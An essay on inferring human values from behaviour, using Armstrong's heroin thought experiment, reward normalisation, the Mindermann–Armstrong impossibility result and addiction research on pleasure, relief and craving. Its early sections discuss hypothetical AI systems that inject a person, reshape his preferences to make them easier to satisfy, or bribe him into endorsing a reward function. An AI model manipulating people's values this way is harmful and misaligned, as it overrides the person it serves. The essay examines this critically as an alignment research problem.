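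A further difficulty is that the potential shaping of the previous section can change the rewards of addiction without changing a man's choices, even if he can enter and leave addiction as he likes. Give being addicted a potential of 100 and not being addicted a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. The reward for each day he stays addicted then changes by 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, the move into addiction gains 90, and the move out loses 100. If he stays addicted forever, the daily losses of 10 have a discounted total of 90 on the day he enters, which cancels the gain on entry. If he leaves, the loss of 100 replaces the remaining daily losses, which would have had the same discounted total. All his choices therefore stay the same, including whether to become addicted and whether to recover.

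So we can infer from his choice of branch how good the addicted days are only if we make assumptions about the value of moving into and out of addiction. We might reasonably reject a bonus of 90 for the moment of injection. It is harder to assume that recovery carries no penalty, because withdrawal can be very unpleasant. A man who hates his days on heroin may still turn down treatment because he fears withdrawal more.

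### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong answered that the problem with subtracting 1000 affects any comparison between two utility functions U and V, since replacing U with U − 1000 can reverse the result. The functions must be normalised before they are compared, which means using a rule to fix the zero and unit of each. He suggested that a rule for comparing separate utility functions might also work for the branches of a compound one. He added that an AI with a compound function chooses the branch where the utility is easiest to satisfy.

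One familiar rule scores the worst outcome in each branch 0 and the best 1. Suppose that the man, if left alone, wants friends, interesting work and art, and the AI can get him six-tenths of the way from his worst outcome to his best. Once injected, he wants only heroin, and the AI can supply all he wants. The branches score 0.6 and 1, so the AI injects him. The rule gives the AI a standing reason to replace wants that are hard to satisfy with ones that are easy to satisfy, which is close to what Armstrong feared. However, the rule assumes that the best outcome is equally good in both branches, and the man's search for heroin is not evidence that it is.

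The commenter replied that the learning process needs no such rule, because inverse reinforcement learning gives the same results whatever constant we add. The commenter's natural way to normalise the branches is to look at what the person does about X. If he never tries to affect it, the AI should give the branches equal value. This default is sensible for a person who understands X and can influence it, but the man in Armstrong's model can't influence the AI's choice.

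In his other reply, Armstrong explained that he had first framed the model in terms of reward signals, thinking the AI could estimate the size of a reward from how the person behaved afterwards. A desperate search for more heroin would then be evidence of higher utility on the branch where the person was injected. The commenter asked why the search wasn't equally evidence that lacking heroin was bad, and Armstrong granted the point.

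They still disagreed about whether the AI makes the man's preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter accepted that the AI manipulates him into reward-seeking behaviour, but argued that he might come to want more heroin than it could provide. Armstrong thought that replacing hard-to-satisfy preferences about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin did make them easier to satisfy. Armstrong also imagined the AI asking the addicted man whether some function r was his true reward function, and promising him heroin if he said yes. An AI that assumed he was rational, and treated the heroin as a minor short-term matter, could conclude that he valued whatever it chose. An observer who accounts for the bribe should conclude only that he wants heroin now.

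The objection refutes Armstrong's original claim that the AI, once it knows how the man behaves, will force heroin on him, but a weaker version of his worry still holds. Three of the five zero points in the table lead the AI to inject the man, and a designer could build one of them into a system without noticing, perhaps because it seems natural to score strong preferences above weak ones. Watching the man for longer would not correct the mistake.

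### Utility that depends on the state

Economists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of an outcome depends on the condition of the world or of the person who receives it. Edi Karni, among others, has studied what we can learn about such functions from people's choices, a problem that arises in cases much more ordinary than forced injections.

Suppose a woman is deciding how much disability insurance to buy. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and u(x, s) the utility of having x pounds in that state. She chooses the policy with the highest total of p(s)u(x, s) over two states, healthy and disabled. If we subtract 1000 from the utility of every outcome in which she is disabled, each policy's total falls by 1000 times the probability of disability. Insurance doesn't affect that probability, so every total falls by the same amount and the same policy is still best. Her purchase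 therefore shows how useful money would be to her if she were disabled, compared with when she is healthy, but not how bad disability would be.

She reveals more if she can change the odds. Suppose she gives up 1 unit of utility to buy a safer car because she believes it lowers her chance of disability by one percentage point. She must then think that being disabled would be more than 100 units worse than being healthy. The 1000 would now make a difference, as it does when the man can reach the light switch. If she thinks the car lowers the risk by only half a point, buying it shows a difference of more than 200 units, so anyone who infers values from such choices has to know or assume how likely she thinks each state is.

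Economists who model repeated choices face this problem whenever a person's own condition is part of the state. Suppose the states are "addicted" and "never addicted", and an analyst using Kang's normalisation picks going without heroin as the anchor action. Setting its reward to 0 in both states assumes that a day without heroin is as good for the addicted man as for the man who never wanted it, so L = N. This gives the table's fourth row, where the AI injects him. If the anchor is taking heroin instead, the analyst assumes that taking it is equally good in both states, which gives the fifth row, where the AI leaves him alone.

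Both anchors give the same predictions of what the man will do if his circumstances don't change, so an economist forecasting his purchases can use either. But they give opposite answers about whether to inject him, so the choice of anchor matters to someone making that decision. If the anchor's value had to be fixed in only one state, the man's other choices might reveal its value in the rest. Because it has to be fixed in every state, the analyst is assuming the very comparison between states that the decision depends on.

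### When the person may not be rational

So far the man has always done what was best by his own utility function, with at most some noise. Armstrong thought that the injection makes him stop doing so. An observer who allows for this possibility has to infer both the man's reward and his planning method, the process that turns what he values into what he does.

Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, illustrates the difficulty with a simple agent. The agent can press a left or a right button, and an outside observer can press a third. The agent starts by pressing the left button repeatedly, and switches to the other button whenever the observer presses the third. After many turns it shuts down. This is a complete description of the agent's behaviour.

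Armstrong describes three rewards that it might plausibly be pursuing. It might value pressing left, in which case the third button overrides its values, as coercive brain surgery might. It might value pressing right, in which case the third button frees it from a constraint, such as an annoying social obligation. Or it might be fully rational, and the third button changes which of the other two gives it pleasure. Suppose pressing left stands for avoiding heroin, pressing right for seeking it, and the third button for the injection. Then the drug may have overridden the man's aversion to heroin or released a desire he had been holding back, or he may now rationally want something he rationally avoided before.

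One commenter objected that the puzzle leaves out the facts needed to solve it. If pressing the third button lowered the agent's evolutionary fitness, the commenter argued, that would be reason to say it had damaged the agent, and so to favour the reward for pressing left. Evidence about how heroin affects a man's body and abilities is relevant, but lower fitness doesn't by itself show that a choice is mistaken. People who use contraception also lower their fitness, and we don't usually conclude that something has overridden their values.

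Mindermann and Armstrong prove a general version of the result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat the planning method, which they call a planner, as a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns the observed behaviour. We can therefore say that the man values heroin above everything, hates it, or doesn't care about it, if we choose a matching planner.

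Getting this wrong could lead to a large loss. Whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which its loss would be at least half as large as the worst loss that any behaviour could cause under any reward function. Watching the person cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what the person does. Varying the environment helped Amin and Singh with agents that always act optimally, but it doesn't necessarily help here, because the person may also make mistakes in the new environments.

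### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They consider three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour. In the first, the person values nothing and has a planner that always produces this behaviour. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and pursues it perfectly. In the third, the person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the worst option.

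All three degenerate explanations are short once we have a description of the behaviour, since each adds only a few fixed instructions. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because applying the planner to the reward has to reproduce the behaviour. Suppose the shortest description of everything the man would ever do takes a million bits, and the extra instructions take a few hundred. Each degenerate explanation is then within about a few hundred bits of the simplest one possible. Reversing the sign of a sensible explanation also adds little length, since it takes only one minus sign on the reward and another on the planner.

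These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that gave the sensible explanation of human behaviour the shortest code, but they would have to know that explanation already.

The paper also argues, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person values. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the explanation has to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's can change with the wording of the question. This argument seems plausible, but the conclusion about sign doesn't depend on it, because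 the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one whether or not both are complicated.

Yet people who watch the man look for heroin often agree about what has gone wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people often agree in their judgements of others' preferences and irrationality. They infer that people share what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation.

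### How far extra assumptions go

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, though he could have stabbed himself. If we assume people are reasonably good at getting what they want, this one choice is strong evidence against the idea that he always does what is worst for him. A few thousand such examples would rule out many absurd reward functions. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions, including the strange ones in his post, are easy to rule out, but he didn't think a few such assumptions would leave only safe or reasonable ones. He expected that writing the assumptions down precisely would be long and difficult.

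The commenter's assumption that people are competent is a good answer to the degenerate explanations. It restores the ordinary conclusion that a man who looks hard for heroin is better off with it than without it, at least in his own present judgement. But we still can't tell whether the drug brings him something very good or relieves something very bad. The assumption may even make Armstrong's original problem worse. If we score explanations by how effectively the man pursues the reward they attribute to him, a resourceful search for heroin will favour the explanation that he values heroin over the explanation that the injection has overridden his values.

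The assumption that people are competent can also be false. Another participant in the discussion imagined a case where human actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would, through effects nobody understands. An AI that assumed people are better than random at getting what they want would have to infer that they want the terrible future.

Looking for inconsistent choices avoids some of this. Suppose someone trades tokens A and E for B, then B for C, then C for A, and ends up with her original A but one E fewer. If she would also trade an A for ten Es, she presumably values Es and has overlooked the loss of one. This assumes that she gets nothing out of trading itself. If the man paid to get rid of his supply each morning and paid again to replace it each night, the same method could show that he was making some mistake, but not whether he made it in the morning or at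 night.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the 2018 result to argue against simply learning people's biases and preferences together. A list of known biases may be incomplete, and a system may not learn biases correctly without some constraint on the kinds of error people make. They favour models in which people make good use of limited time and thought. Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered this idea and doubted that anyone could carry it out in practice. They also objected to a version that explains biases as optimal in ancestral environments, because it treats evolution's goals as roughly the same as people's. In the heroin case, a model of limited thought might explain why the man looks in the wrong places or forgets that his dealer is away, but it would not supply a zero point.

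### Rewards that an AI system can influence

Even if we knew the man's values both before and after the injection, a system that can change his values would still need a rule for which of them to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that once a person's preferences change, it becomes unclear what it means to align an AI system with that person. In separate work the same year, Carroll and other co-authors examined rewards that an AI system can influence.

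Suppose that before any injection, the man values his ordinary life at 1 and a life on heroin at −5. After the injection, he would value the life on heroin at 2 and a return to his ordinary life at −2. An AI that serves his present values would not inject him. An AI that scores each life by the values he would have while living it would compare 2 with 1 and inject him. This is Armstrong's result again, and it again assumes that the two sets of numbers share a scale.

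Serving present values looks better here, but it has a strange result if the AI meets the man a week after someone else has injected him. His present values then favour heroin, so the AI would have to keep supplying it and never offer a cure. We could instead let the AI change his values only if he would approve both before and after. That rule protects him from the injection, but it also rules out curing him, and it would stop anyone from taking a reluctant child to piano lessons that she would later love.

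Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general AI assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected would have to agree on, rather than simply try to satisfy preferences. A decent pharmacist doesn't inject a customer with heroin, even if he estimates that the customer will be glad of it later, and an AI held to similar standards wouldn't need to know H, L or N to refuse. A doctor deciding how to treat a man who is already addicted would still want to know whether the man is seeking pleasure or relief.

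## Pleasure, relief and craving as explanations of drug seeking

Most psychological theories of addiction build on one of three ideas about why people keep looking for a drug. The drug may feel good, it may stop them feeling bad, or things they associate with it may draw them towards it even when it brings little pleasure or relief. For the man looking for heroin, these ideas imply different values for having the drug (H), lacking it (L) and never having wanted it (N). The table illustrates these values with invented numbers, and its fifth column assumes he can always get the drug.

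| Account | H | L | N | Gain from having started | Gain from a dose tonight | If going without stopped feeling bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | He would search as hard |
| Relief | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | He would stop |
| Craving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | He would search as hard |

According to the craving account, he searches as if a dose would gain him 10, although it would gain him only 1. We can't distinguish the three accounts by watching him search, but we might by running experiments that measure or change how an animal or person feels.

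### The drug as a source of pleasure

Pleasure is the obvious explanation of many people's early drug use. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. The weakest current a rat will work for is called its threshold. Koob reports that all addictive drugs lower the threshold at first, so the rat will work for a current that was previously too weak. The drugs seem to make the brain's reward system more responsive, though the threshold measures behavior rather than feeling.

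People's choices fit this account too. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) reviews experiments in which drug users choose repeatedly between a drug and an alternative such as food. More severely dependent people choose the drug more often and will pay more for it. Hogarth takes this as evidence that they expect the drug to be worth more. But their willingness to pay more shows only that H − L is larger, and they could be paying for relief.

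The pleasure account explains long-term drug use less well, because people with addictions often say the drug has lost its value for them, yet they keep taking it. *Alternating self-administration sessions of cocaine and heroin impact drug-related motivation and vocalisations* shows that drug intake in rats can rise while pleasure falls. As the experimenters reduced the heroin dose from day to day, the rats took more to compensate, but they made fewer 50-kHz ultrasonic calls, which researchers treat as a sign of positive feeling.

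The pleasure account is consistent with this result, because a rat that gets less pleasure from each infusion needs more infusions to get the same total. The patient who gets half a dose and keeps asking for more may be doing so for the same reason. But if so, the number of doses an animal takes is a poor measure of how much pleasure each dose gives.

### A drug that only cures its own withdrawal

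Relief can produce strong seeking without pleasure, as in the case mentioned earlier of a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Suppose a woman's first pill has no effect that day, but from the next day on she feels normal on days when she takes another and terrible on days when she doesn't. If a normal day is worth 0 and a day without a pill is worth −10, then H and N are both 0 and L is −10.

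Now suppose the pill costs her 4 a day on the same scale. She buys it every day because −4 is better than −10, and she would pay anything up to 10. Buying it leaves her 6 a day better off than going without. But she is 4 a day worse off than she was before her first pill, and 10 worse off on any day when the shop runs out.

Nobody gains by starting this drug, however hard its users look for it. They may gain by stopping. If the symptoms end for good after two weeks without pills, stopping costs her 14 days at −10, or 140 in total. Carrying on costs 4 a day for as long as she lives, so she comes out ahead if she has more than 35 days left. If she is still taking the pill after ten years, relief can explain why she took it on any given morning, but we need something else to explain why she never stopped. She may not know that the symptoms would end, or she may care much more about today than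 about next month. (Theories of rational addiction deal with choices of this kind.)

Relief also can't explain why she took her first pill. She must have taken it by mistake, under pressure, or because someone forced her to, as with the heroin. Psychologists who emphasise relief therefore usually say that pleasure helps explain why people start taking a drug.

Caffeine may be a mild example of a drug sought for relief. Jack James and Peter Rogers argued in a 2005 review that the lift regular coffee drinkers get from caffeine is mostly the end of a withdrawal that began overnight. If they are right, caffeine only brings regular coffee drinkers back to how people who never drink coffee already feel, though they may still enjoy the taste.

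### How the bad state could grow

In 1974, Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a general theory of how relief could take over from pleasure. According to their opponent-process theory, any strong feeling sets off an opposite feeling that counteracts it. In Koob's summary of how this applies to drugs, the *a-process* is the good feeling, which begins soon after the dose and closely follows its strength and duration. The *b-process* is the bad feeling, which starts late, builds up and fades slowly, and gets larger each time the person takes the drug.

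Suppose a person's feeling equals the a-process minus the b-process, and the a-process is 10 each time he takes the drug. If the b-process is 2 after the first few doses, he feels 8 on the drug and −2 after it wears off. If the b-process has grown to 9 after several hundred doses, he feels 1 on the drug and −9 afterwards.

The theory also covers feelings that start out bad. Solomon gave the example of parachutists, who are terrified on their first jumps and mostly dazed after landing. With practice, the terror shrinks to something like nervous eagerness, and a long exhilaration follows the jump. Someone who watched only the jumping might conclude that the fall itself is pleasurable, although the pleasure comes afterwards.

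In the drug example, the man's two levels both fall by 7, so the difference between them stays the same. Early on, another dose takes him from −2 to 8, and later it takes him from −9 to 1. He gains 10 each time, so if he seeks in proportion to the gain, he will seek no harder than before. This is the constant shift from the formal results, now in a psychological theory, and it creates a problem for the theory as well as for the observer. A growing b-process makes the man's life worse, but by itself it doesn't explain why people seek drugs harder as addiction develops. To explain that, we have to add another assumption, such as that people work harder to escape a bad feeling than to gain an equal amount of good feeling.

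In Koob's own theory, repeated use also weakens the response of the brain's reward system and activates its stress systems, partly through two chemicals called CRF and dynorphin. The person's mood no longer returns to its old baseline between episodes of use, so each episode starts from a lower point. Koob calls the result a reward deficit and a stress surfeit, and he thinks the stress is one of the main sources of negative reinforcement in addiction.

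The brain-stimulation experiments support part of this. Withdrawal from cocaine, amphetamine, opioids, cannabinoids, nicotine or alcohol raises rats' thresholds, sometimes for up to a week. This alone doesn't show that the rats feel bad, because a rat that felt neutral but had become less able to enjoy things would also need a stronger current before it would work. Experiments with drugs that block CRF are more direct evidence. Koob reports that CRF blockers reduce both anxious behaviour and the rise in thresholds during withdrawal, and that they reduce compulsive-like drug taking in rats that have had long access to a drug. If reducing the distress also reduces the drug taking, the rats were probably taking the drug partly to escape the distress.

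Rats' calls suggest that they can feel bad even while taking a drug. In *Chronic Fentanyl Self-Administration Generates a Shift toward Negative Affect in Rats*, rats that repeatedly gave themselves fentanyl, a strong opioid, made fewer positive calls and more 22-kHz calls, which researchers associate with distress. The paper also cites research in which people's liking for the effects of fentanyl fell below its starting level over time. In earlier work on cocaine by the same researchers, rats made positive calls while they were first loading up on the drug. During the five or more hours they spent topping it up, they made no positive calls, and most of their calls were distress calls.

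The researchers infer that negative reinforcement kept the rats taking cocaine in those hours. This may be right, but the calls show that the rats were distressed, without showing that each infusion reduced the distress. Either way, animals seem able to keep seeking a drug when even H is below 0.

### Bad states that come before the drug

Hogarth argues that addiction consists mainly of choices people make when they feel bad, whether from withdrawal or from depression, anxiety, pain or stress. Some people already value a drug highly, and when they feel bad they expect even more from it because it has helped before. For the moment, this expectation outweighs their wish to abstain. On this view, they are pursuing a goal based on what they expect the drug to do for them.

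Hogarth describes an experiment that tests both parts of the idea. Smokers learned to make one response for tobacco points and another for food points, and then smoked until they had had enough. The experimenters put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one, and had them choose again without showing them what they had won. The smokers in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as we would expect of people who had just smoked. A bad mood counteracted this drop. The smokers saw no results during the test that they could learn from, so they must have been acting on what they expected tobacco to be worth.

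The bad mood therefore increased the value difference. A drug that provides this kind of relief can still do a person good, depending on what their life was like before. Suppose a man was already depressed, and his days were worth −5. If heroin brings him up to 0 and he is no worse without it than he used to be, then H = 0 and both L and N are −5. He is seeking relief, but he gained 5 by starting. If heroin later deepens his depression so that L falls to −12, he will have more reason both to seek it on any given night and to regret having begun.

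Negative reinforcement therefore doesn't show whether someone was better off before the drug. The woman with the pill and the depressed man could search in exactly the same way, even though she is escaping a state the pill produced and he is escaping one he already had.

### Cues that bring withdrawal back

One way to test the relief account is to make an animal feel bad and see whether it takes more of the drug. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, can do this because it competes with heroin for the same receptors and quickly brings on withdrawal in a dependent animal. In *Heroin addiction engages negative emotional learning brain circuits in rats*, Carmack, Keeley and colleagues (2019) let ten rats give themselves heroin for 12 hours a day and eleven others for one hour a day. The 12-hour group soon took more and more, while the one-hour group's intake stayed steady.

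Half an hour into some sessions, the experimenters injected the rats with naloxone and exposed them for 30 minutes to bedding scented with lemon or vanilla. In other sessions they injected salt water and used the other scent. The naloxone dose was high enough to make dependent rats avoid places where they had received it, but too low to cause physical symptoms such as shaking.

Both groups took more heroin after naloxone. This is weak evidence for relief, because naloxone also blocks some of heroin's effects, and a rat might take more to get the usual effect. In the important test, the experimenters presented the scents without naloxone. The scent that had been paired with naloxone led the 12-hour rats to take more heroin, but not the one-hour rats. In a separate test with 12-hour rats, after extinction had reduced their heroin seeking, the naloxone scent revived it more than the salt-water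 scent did.

The rats may have learned to associate the naloxone scent with taking a lot of heroin, which would make it attractive rather than unpleasant, but this doesn't seem to explain their response. The one-hour rats had also taken extra heroin in its presence, and they didn't respond to it later. The groups differed in how dependent they were, and so in how bad naloxone probably made them feel. Kenny, Chen and colleagues (2006) had already used a cue of sounds and lights in a similar experiment, reported in *Conditioned Withdrawal Drives Heroin Consumption and Decreases Reward Sensitivity*. The cue raised dependent rats' heroin intake and also their brain-stimulation thresholds, as withdrawal itself does. We would not expect this if the rats had simply learned to associate the cue with pleasure.

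These two experiments are good evidence that a cue can lower L for a dependent rat and that the rat responds by taking more heroin. They don't show that relief is the rats' only motive, or that heroin had stopped being pleasant. Carmack and colleagues think that cues keep drug use going both by bringing on bad states that the drug removes and by making the drug more attractive.

Withdrawal might also increase drug seeking in the way that hunger increases food seeking. Hunger makes food more rewarding, and we don't usually describe eating as only an escape from hunger. In *The role of withdrawal in heroin addiction*, Hutcheson, Everitt and colleagues (2001) suggested that withdrawal similarly makes heroin more rewarding. They found that withdrawal made dependent rats seek heroin more only if the rats had previously had heroin while in withdrawal. A rat therefore has to learn what heroin is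 worth in withdrawal before withdrawal makes it seek more heroin.

This result fits Hogarth's view that animals and people act on the value they expect. It doesn't show that the rat expects pleasure, because the rat may instead have learned that heroin stops it feeling bad.

### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed another explanation, incentive sensitisation, in 1993. Animals and people learn which sights, sounds and places go with a reward, and a dopamine system in the brain makes these cues attractive in themselves. A needle or a familiar street corner catches the man's attention and draws him towards heroin. In some people, repeated drug use makes this system more reactive, and it can stay that way long after the last dose. The cues then attract them more strongly, without the drug becoming more pleasurable.

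Robinson and Berridge call the pleasure "liking" and the pull "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish the pull from wanting something because it would be good to have. The two usually go together, but experimenters can separate them. Researchers measure liking in rats by the characteristic way they lick their lips when they taste sugar. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine won't seek food, but they react to sugar in their mouths as other rats do.

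In a 2025 review, Robinson and Berridge continued to defend the theory. They discussed people with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that boost dopamine. Some come to take far more of the medicine than they need, and some begin to gamble compulsively. This case is useful because the patients did not start taking the medicines for pleasure.

A review of research on heroin and cocaine, *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, matches liking and wanting to two terms from economics. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels, and decision utility is the weight it carries in a choice. An observer who infers a reward from the man's behaviour learns his decision utility. If incentive sensitisation is right, the observer could measure this perfectly, with the correct zero point, and still be wrong about how good heroin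 is for him. If the pleasure or relief account is right, his behaviour at least shows roughly how much a dose would improve his evening.

Hogarth challenges the theory with evidence that people with more severe dependence don't reliably react more strongly to drug cues in experiments, though we would expect them to if sensitivity to cues were the main cause of addiction. A photograph of a syringe in a laboratory may be too weak a cue to bring out the effect. Still, the best demonstrations that wanting can change independently of liking are in animals.

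### Rats that pursue a painful object

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a virus to make neurons in part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, respond to laser light. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a shock when touched, and turned on the laser whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then avoided it.

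The stimulated rats kept coming back to the rod. On average they received five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third, and many of them chewed the rod. When the experimenters put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it repeatedly. The rats even worked to hear a sound they had previously heard near the rod.

This is surprising largely because the shocks still seemed to hurt. The rats flinched at each one, as the controls did. When the experimenters left the laser off, the rats touched the rod at least once, then mostly stopped chewing it and kicked bedding towards it, as rats do to defend themselves against a threat. They seem to have known all along that the rod was unpleasant.

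Another possibility is that the rats enjoyed the laser and put up with the shocks to get it. Only 7 of 29 rats would work reliably for the laser alone, and those 7 were no more attracted to their targets than the rest. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, examined this possibility with larger groups than in the earlier experiment. Their stimulated rats received about 14 shocks a session, and the controls fewer than 2. About 60 per cent of the stimulated rats would work for the laser alone, but the others received nearly as many shocks. Any rat could have had the laser without the shocks by sitting close to the rod, but none did.

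A similar rod that gave no shocks didn't attract the rats in either experiment, even with the laser, so the shock seems to add to the attraction. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation intensifies a response to things that already matter to the rat, whether good or bad. They add that the rats may want the rod without wanting to be shocked. The rats sometimes held back a paw as if to avoid the shock, then sniffed too closely and were shocked anyway.

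In the same study, the researchers gave other rats a choice between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with one of the two. By the fourth day, the rats chose the reward paired with the laser 87 per cent of the time, while the controls chose the two about equally often. An observer who saw only the choices would conclude that some of these rats found cocaine far better than sugar and others found it far worse, but the experimenters had determined each rat's preference by choosing which reward to pair with the laser.

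The rod experiments show that a rat can strongly pursue something even when getting it is unpleasant and leaving it alone appears to do the rat no harm. So strong pursuit doesn't imply a large positive reward, at least if "reward" means something good for the animal. An observer could still assign a reward to approaching the rod, as in the "good walk" column for setting out to get heroin, but this would only redescribe what the rat does. However, the effect requires an artificial stimulus, and the attraction fades when the stimulus stops. We can't tell from these experiments how much of an ordinary person's craving works this way.

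### Monkeys that worked for shocks

Animals can work for a painful outcome without any brain stimulation. In an experiment reported in 1968, Roger Kelleher and William Morse trained two squirrel monkeys to press a key for food, then arranged for some presses to produce electric shocks as well, and finally took away the food. The monkeys kept pressing when the only result was a shock about every ten minutes. They pressed faster as the ten minutes ran out, as animals do when food is due at the end of an interval.

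For one monkey, Kelleher and Morse added an eleventh minute in which every press produced a shock. The monkey pressed more and more over the first ten minutes and then much less in the eleventh. The same shock could therefore maintain or reduce pressing, depending on how it was scheduled.

By the usual definition, the shock was a positive reinforcer in the first ten minutes. But it is unlikely that the monkey enjoyed the shock for ten minutes and disliked it in the eleventh. Its training more likely explains the pressing, since it had learned to press in a setting where presses and shocks went together with food. Relief could also play a part, because a shock may have come to signal that a safe period was about to begin. On either explanation, the monkey's persistence is poor evidence that the shock itself was good for it.

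### Relapse and resistance

People often return to a drug months or years after their withdrawal symptoms have ended. This is the main objection to the view that they take it only to relieve withdrawal. Rats also keep seeking a drug for some time after they lose access to it. *Dissociation of intake and incentive sensitization during intermittent- and continuous-access heroin self-administration* cites earlier studies in which rats' seeking of opioid cues rose until 15 days after their last dose and stayed high for up to 30. In the paper's own experiment, seeking fell between day 7 and day 14, possibly because the rats had received a smaller dose of heroin or because the experimenters tested the same rats twice.

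Defenders of the relief account have two good replies. First, cues can bring withdrawal back, as in the experiments with scented bedding, so a visit to his old neighbourhood could make the man feel ill long after he has recovered. Second, bad feelings outlast the obvious symptoms. Koob believes the reward system remains abnormal through a long period of abstinence, and Hand, Paterson and Lingford-Hughes (2024), in *Re-evaluating our focus in addiction*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to negative emotion as a cause of relapse.

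But the wider the range of bad feelings the account includes, the harder it is to test. Most people are unhappy at some point in any given month, so some unhappiness will usually precede a relapse. Showing that treating the unhappiness prevents the relapse would be better evidence. Incentive sensitisation explains late relapse more directly, since the sensitised response to cues can persist after all the symptoms have gone.

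The craving account has trouble with a different fact, which is that people with addictions often do resist. If craving were irresistible, small changes in costs and rewards would make no difference. Yet Hogarth reports that people choose a drug less often if the alternative is larger, if the drug takes more effort or comes later, or if they have just seen a health warning. (Tests in which drug seeking brings punishment belong with the experiments on extinction and habit.)

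In 2012, the philosopher Hanna Pickard used evidence of this kind to argue that drug use in addiction is a choice. She noted that most people who become dependent stop by their early thirties, and that those who don't often have other psychiatric problems. She proposed that these people keep using drugs because drugs relieve severe distress, and that it is reasonable to want this relief. Her proposal agrees with many users' own explanations. It is also close to Hogarth's account, and it implies that an observer can learn something about a person's situation from their persistent drug use.

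Richard Holton and Berridge took a middle position in 2013. They accepted that people can resist their cravings and that incentives help them resist. But they argued that addiction produces unusually strong desires that don't depend on whether the person likes the drug or thinks it worth having. Resisting such a desire takes self-control, which is hard to keep up for months.

I find this the most plausible reading of the evidence on incentives. The man would give up a dose for £100, which shows that the pull on him is limited and gives us a measure of its strength in money. It doesn't show that the dose would be worth nearly £100 to him once he had it. Self-reports could help, but people may partly reconstruct their memories of how a drug felt, and someone who feels drawn to a drug without knowing why may say that it helps him relax.

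### Different people, drugs and stages

The accounts conflict if each claims to be the whole explanation of addiction, but otherwise they can be compatible. Koob describes the idea that addiction may begin with positive reinforcement, perhaps including a form of incentive sensitisation, and move on to strong negative reinforcement as the opponent processes grow. Hogarth thinks choice under negative affect is the main cause, but he allows that several mechanisms may operate at once, and that they may differ from person to person, between stimulants and depressants, and between looking for a drug and taking it. He adds that researchers don't yet have adequate methods for separating these mechanisms.

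All three explanations could apply to one man on the same evening. Suppose he searches with a strength of 10, with expected pleasure contributing 3, expected relief 5 and the pull of cues 2. If N is 0, then H is 3 and L is −5. A dose would gain him 8, a little less than the 10 his behaviour suggests. If he could always get the drug, he would have gained 3 by starting to use it. Five years later, pleasure might contribute 1, relief 6 and cues 3. He would search as hard as before, but a dose would now gain him 7, and H would have fallen to 1 and L to −6.

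His doctor could try to separate these contributions by preventing withdrawal and seeing whether he still looks for heroin. A dose of methadone, a long-acting opioid, prevents withdrawal for about a day. Many patients who take methadone use less heroin, and some continue to use it. But methadone also makes people tolerant to heroin, so heroin feels less good. If the man stopped looking, his doctor still wouldn't know whether he had been looking for relief or for pleasure.

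## What seeking measures after the reward has stopped

Suppose the man's dealer leaves town for good, but two weeks later the man still goes to the corner where they used to meet. He may go because heroin matters a great deal to him, or because the dealer was always unreliable and a two-week absence is not unusual. Someone watching the corner would see the same visits in either case.

In extinction, experimenters stop delivering a reward, and they sometimes treat the animal's continued responding as a measure of how much it wants that reward. *Differential roles of the prefrontal cortical subregions and basolateral amygdala*, for example, used rats' seeking in extinction, along with breakpoint, to check whether brain lesions had changed the incentive value of cocaine. But how long an animal responds also depends on what it expects, and a simple calculation shows that expectation can matter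 more than value.

### A lever that may have stopped paying

Suppose an agent can press a lever whose supply of reward is either on or permanently off. Each reward adds 10 units of value, which could be a move from 0 to 10 or from −10 to 0, and each press subtracts 0.05. The agent starts at even odds that the supply is on and revises the odds after each press. It keeps pressing as long as the expected gain from the next press is more than the 0.05 it subtracts.

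If every press delivers the reward while the supply is on, the agent can tell from one unrewarded press that the supply is off. It then stops pressing, whether the reward is worth 10 or 10,000.

Now suppose a press has a one-in-ten chance of producing the reward while the supply is on. A failure is then weak evidence that the supply is off, because nine presses in ten would fail even if it were on. Each failure multiplies the odds that the supply is on by 0.9. If the supply were certainly on, a press would yield 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, so pressing is worthwhile while the probability that the supply is on exceeds 0.05, or odds of about 0.0526 to 1. The odds are 0.0581 after 27 failures and 0.0523 after 28, so the agent stops after the 28th failure.

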